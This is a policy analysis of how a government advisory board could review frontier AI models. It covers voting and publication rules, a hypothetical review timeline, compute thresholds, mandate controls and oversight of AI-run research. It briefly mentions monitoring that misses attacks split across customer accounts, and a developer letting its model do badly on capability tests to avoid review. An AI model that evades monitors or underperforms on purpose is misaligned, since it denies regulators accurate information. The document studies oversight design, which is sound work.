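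A common hazard scale could keep the workload manageable. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes one, based on the levels the government uses for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Staff could give models at the lower levels a short check.

An advisory board should decide by simple majority. Schuett and colleagues point out that a high voting threshold favours inaction. On Hastings-Woodhouse's board, inaction would keep a model from going ahead, but on an advisory board it would keep a warning from reaching the regulator. Requiring a supermajority would therefore make the advisory board less cautious.

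The regulator would have seven days to accept or reject the advice and give its reasons. The board would publish its letter, the vote and any dissents ten days after the decision. It could redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not its conclusion. The developer could request further redactions, and the board would decide whether to make them. A legislative committee would get the full text so that it could check whether the redactions were justified.

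### One review, day by day

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and wants to sell the public access to it.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer tells the regulator that it cannot rule out that the model could break into well-defended systems. The standstill begins. The regulator asks the board whether the safeguards would stop a customer from using the model for such an attack. |
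| 2 | Three of the twelve members step aside because of recent ties to the developer. The chair assigns four of the others and six staff. |
| 3–5 | The group reads the safety case. It describes 400 attempts to get around the safeguards but includes logs for only 310. The group asks for the other 90 and for all related incident reports. |
| 6 | The developer sends the logs but withholds two incident reports as trade secrets. |
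| 7 | The regulator orders the developer to hand over the reports, and it does. |
| 8–13 | Government testers repeat some of the attempts. The monitoring catches attacks from a single account but often misses attacks that a customer splits between several accounts. |
| 14 | The group questions the developer's engineers in a closed session, and then the testers without the developer in the room. |
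| 15–16 | The group drafts a letter. The developer gets a day to correct factual mistakes and mark its secrets. |
| 17 | The nine remaining members vote seven to two to recommend access only for approved security teams until the developer fixes the monitoring. One dissenter would allow a general release, and the other would allow none. |
| 18 | The board sends the letter to the regulator. |
| 25 | The regulator accepts the advice, gives its reasons and permits the limited release. |
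| 35 | The board publishes the letter with the details of the split attack blacked out. |

### Would this be fast enough?

The release of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra provides a real timetable to test this against. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that Astra might reach "critical" cyber capability, the top level in the company's safety framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It began rolling the model out to selected customers 27 days later, on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

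If day 1 had been 7 August, the regulator would have decided on 31 August, three days before the rollout. The defence nuclear board's timetable would have been too slow. The Secretary of Energy has 45 days to reply to a published recommendation, so an answer could have come as late as 21 September, or 21 October with the 30 days for comments on a draft.

But the review in this invented example finishes on time only because little goes wrong. If the developer had gone to court to challenge the order for the incident reports, the three spare days would soon have run out. The time limit should therefore pause whenever a developer withholds something, so that the developer gains nothing by delaying.

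The testers in the example also have only six days, the same time the outside researchers had on site after the Hugging Face attack. A review that starts a month before release, with no earlier work to build on, will probably be shallow, however well the board organises it.

Starting earlier would help more than working faster. The 27 days run from OpenAI's public warning, and the company may have had worrying test results before then. With a checkpoint before internal use, the staff would already have known the model and its safeguards by August, and could have spent the month on whatever had changed. If the review period began only when a developer formally put its own model in the top category, the developer would in effect decide how long the board had.

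The wait could also be longer. Demis Hassabis's proposed review of up to 30 days before release would have added only three days to Astra's timetable. Amodei has suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Waiting that long before release would leave time to repair the monitoring and test it again.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. So a developer can bear a delay that long when it chooses to, and the delay would harm it less if its competitors had to wait as well.

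Some dangers need a response in less than 25 days. If a model has broken into another company's systems, the regulator should order a halt at once and ask the board afterwards whether the developer can safely resume. The board would then need to meet within a day or two, so its rules must let the chair call a meeting without the regulator's permission.

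## How should such a board's mandate be allowed to change?

A precise mandate for an AI board can go out of date within a year. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised the EU on which models its AI Act should treat as the most risky. They acknowledged that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before several developers released reasoning models, which give better answers by computing for longer after receiving a question.

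An open remit, with a clause such as "other duties as requested", never goes out of date, but the regulator can use it to load the board with unrelated work, and members can use it to pursue their own interests. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar dilemma in AI policy generally, where acting too early can entrench a policy that doesn't work, while waiting leaves society exposed.

### Compute, capability or harm

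A law can define which models a board examines by the computing power used to train them, by what they can do, or by the harm they might cause.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the company's secrets. But it is a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms achieve the same results with fewer operations. The think tank CERRE (2025) also objects that a single number departs from the principle of treating all technologies alike. Drafters must also specify which operations count. The AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI left this unclear, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025).

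A scope based on measured capability is closer to what a board cares about. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining the results of several standard tests into one score to identify models that match the most advanced ones. However, such a scope cannot trigger a review before training, because there is no model to test yet. Tests also become too easy as models improve, and a developer that wants to avoid review has a reason to let its model do badly on them.

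A scope based on harm, such as mass-casualty attacks or loss of human control, should last longest because those dangers don't depend on a particular technique. But it doesn't tell a developer whether it must submit a given model, and it can easily spread to other harms. Researchers have suggested that the EU also consider a model's reach. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* says this change could cover more companies and require regulators to learn about bias and misinformation. A board of security and biology specialists would have no special expertise in either subject.

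The best remit would combine three approaches. The statute would list the harms the board covers, developers would notify the board when a model passed a compute threshold, and the board could also review a smaller model that looked dangerous.

### The EU's compute threshold

The AI Act uses both compute and capability. It presumes that a model has the capabilities linked to systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

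In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) identified one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing the threshold, and a few others that had probably crossed it. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above the threshold, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which is also the source of the forecast in the table.

| Date | Models above 10^25 operations | Models above 10^26 operations |
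|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | One reported, a few more estimated | None known |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 103 to 306, median 165 | 45 to 148, median 81 |

Some of the early growth comes from better counting. The research organisation Epoch AI later listed 33 models above 10^25, and at least ten of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, were already out in July 2024. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models were also above 10^25. Developers often don't publish these figures, so it had to infer many of them from test results.

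Even so, the forecast growth would overwhelm a small board. An increase from 30 models to 165 by the end of 2028 means about 37 new models a year. At three reviews each, a board would have about 110 reviews a year, while the twelve half-time members of the model board could manage about 30. The forecast does not translate directly into the number of models the Act covers, but the gap between workload and capacity is large.

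Erben and colleagues recommended reviewing the threshold twice a year and raising it to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. At 10^26, the same calculation still gives about 65 reviews a year. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold would keep pace for only about a year and a half. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

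The threshold may need to go down as well as up. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they let a model become dangerous with less training. Limited staff is a reason to raise it, as is progress in society's defenses against what older models can do.

The law could adjust the threshold automatically, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. The largest on Epoch AI's list was xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Six of the 25 models with a numerical estimate would then be above the threshold, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra but not Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about a year later and probably took less compute to train. An automatic rule can therefore miss efficient new models while covering old ones. Erben and colleagues add that developers would find such a rule hard to plan around and might time their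 disclosures to influence the threshold. They lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, although that also makes sudden changes possible.

The AI Act has no automatic formula for updating its compute threshold, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. The Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary", which in practice lets it choose the timing. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026 but put off work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. As of 27 July, the threshold in the text of the Act was still 10^25. A board's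 statute should instead require a published decision every six months, with reasons, even if the decision is to change nothing.

### Seven controls

A threshold determines which models a board sees, but the board's tasks can also change. These controls would make such changes harder to hide or abuse.

| Control | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | New techniques falling outside the remit | Its breadth leaves room for overreach |
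| List of excluded questions | The board chasing the news or ruling on values | An excluded subject may become urgent |
| Public register of scope changes | Drift that nobody notices | Paperwork, and it blocks nothing by itself |
| Outside consent for new tasks | The board or the regulator widening the remit alone | Delay, and a chance to block useful work |
| Money attached to each new task | New work crowding out old work | Whoever controls the money can veto the task |
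| Scheduled outside review | A bad remit lasting for decades | Staff time, and a hostile government may pick the reviewers |
| A core that only the legislature can cut | Officials emptying the remit by order | Correcting a mistake takes a new law |

The board's purpose could be to advise the regulator on whether advanced AI might cause mass casualties or escape human control, at any stage of its development or use. Its mandate might exclude questions about copyright, bias in hiring, jobs, and whether anyone broke the law, but it should never stop the board from seeing a document. A developer should have to hand over the documents the board requests before disputing whether they fall within its remit, to avoid delays like the one over the Pantex testers.

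The register should record losses as well as additions, including any fall in referrals like the FDA's for new drugs.

Consent to a change in the board's mandate should come from outside both the board and the regulator. A legislative committee could have 30 days to object to a new task. In the United States, the committee could only hold a hearing and ask questions, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot veto executive decisions without passing a law.

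Attaching money to new tasks guards against under-resourcing, a problem the EU already has. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff as its new powers were about to begin (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The model board would spend about $15 million on 30 reviews, or $500,000 each. A request for ten more reviews should therefore come with up to $5 million, though less if the staff already know the AI models.

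Expiry dates are the harshest form of scheduled review, and two American cases suggest that they can fail in opposite ways. NIH filed a new two-year charter for its biotechnology committee days before what was supposed to be the committee's last meeting, so a renewal doesn't prove that anyone thinks a committee is useful. The defence nuclear board lost its quorum as members' terms ran out. In neither case does expiry seem to have prompted a serious review of the remit, though two cases cannot show how expiry clauses work in general.

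The AI Act uses a less strict rule for the Commission's power to change the threshold. The power lasts five years from August 2024, and the Commission must report on it at least nine months before that period ends. It then renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects in time, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*. Either body can also revoke the power at any time.

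The same default would suit an AI board, because a legislature could not close it through inattention. But the review reports might go unread. The Commission's first report is not due until late 2028, so the EU has no experience of this yet. A board's reviewers should come from outside the regulator and report every two years, and the legislature should have to hold a hearing on their findings.

### When AI systems do the research

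Suppose AI systems take over most of a developer's research, designing and running experiments and improving the next model, while the developer keeps its best model for internal use. A remit limited to public releases would not cover this. A compute threshold might not cover it either if the systems found improvements that needed little extra training. Erben and colleagues recommend a counting rule that refers to "deployed models", so covering a model that never leaves the company might require separate wording. They also warn that continuous training has no single starting point at which a developer could notify the regulator.

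The purpose clause works well in this case because "at any stage" covers internal research. Including that research would be useful adaptation under the test for overreach, because the hazard is the same and probably nobody else would do the work. However, the board might need new staff who understand automated research.

The model board already reviews an AI model before the AI starts helping with research, but an AI model that changes every week needs more than one review. The board could add monthly inspections, with an entry in the register and more money. It would not need outside consent, because the inspections would still be within its original purpose.

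The list of excluded questions could become a problem because developers will probably ask for an exemption for internal research, like the disputed one in the AI Act. The AI Office is at least paying attention to internal AI research. According to Uuk, the Office's November briefing to the Act's advisory forum covered the automation of AI research.

### When an incident creates a demand for an investigator

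The Hugging Face attack became public days before the Commission gained the power to fine AI developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Digital SME Alliance, a small-business group, complained that Europe had responded with "silence". Under such pressure, a government might turn its advisory board into an investigator because the board already has the experts.

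Having an advisory board investigate incidents would make it worse at advising. Engineers may stop telling it about near misses if it can later assign blame. If the board had advised that the failed safeguards were good enough, it would also be investigating its own mistake.

The EU does not need to take this risk because, according to Mondaq, the AI Office already has investigative powers backed by fines for misleading answers. The scientific panel could therefore contribute questions without running the investigation. Excluding questions of legal blame would keep a board in a similar role, while still letting it ask which safeguard failed and whether other developers rely on the same one.

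That exclusion would be a problem in a country with no investigator. The United States has left its Cyber Safety Review Board without members, and the bill for a new investigations board may lapse in January. In that situation, the legislature could assign the AI board to an inquiry for six months, with separate funding. Members who had reviewed the model would not take part. An expiry date is useful here because it ends the temporary task but keeps the board in place.

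### When a government wants only the legal minimum

Executive Order 14300 cut the American reactor committee back to its statutory duties, so a statute should set out everything an AI board cannot do without. It should cover the board's reviews before training, internal use and release, its right to open a review, its access to files, the regulator's duty to respond, and publication. A duty to "advise on AI safety" would be too vague, because a hostile regulator could satisfy it with one meeting a year.

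Even a precisely worded core mandate is vulnerable if officials can change the compute threshold that determines which models the board reviews. If a regulator raised the threshold to 10^30 operations, the board would keep all its duties but have no models to review.

The statute could prevent this by guaranteeing that the board reviews at least the ten new models with the most training compute each year, whatever the threshold. This minimum would keep pace with the technology, but it depends on developers reporting their compute honestly. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two estimates of training compute from each developer, one based on its hardware and one on the model's size and training data. If the two differ by more than a factor of ten, the regulator should investigate.

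The other controls are weaker in this case. The register would make the cuts public, but a government that announces them itself may not mind. The government could also choose outside reviewers who already agree with it.

### Where no clause helps

The defence nuclear board has only one member, despite its detailed statute and strong right to information. A statute can't make a president nominate members or make a legislature object when seats stay empty. Protecting the core of a mandate also doesn't help if the legislature itself wants to cut it, as the House voted in November to do with the reactor committee's.

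Outside pressure can also weaken the authority that a board advises. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reported. If the Commission became reluctant to act against American AI developers, a stronger mandate for its scientific panel would not change that.

Drafters can still give influential people a reason to want a working board. The model board's 60-day standstill gives developers such a reason, but developers who would rather have no board could lobby to abolish the standstill instead.
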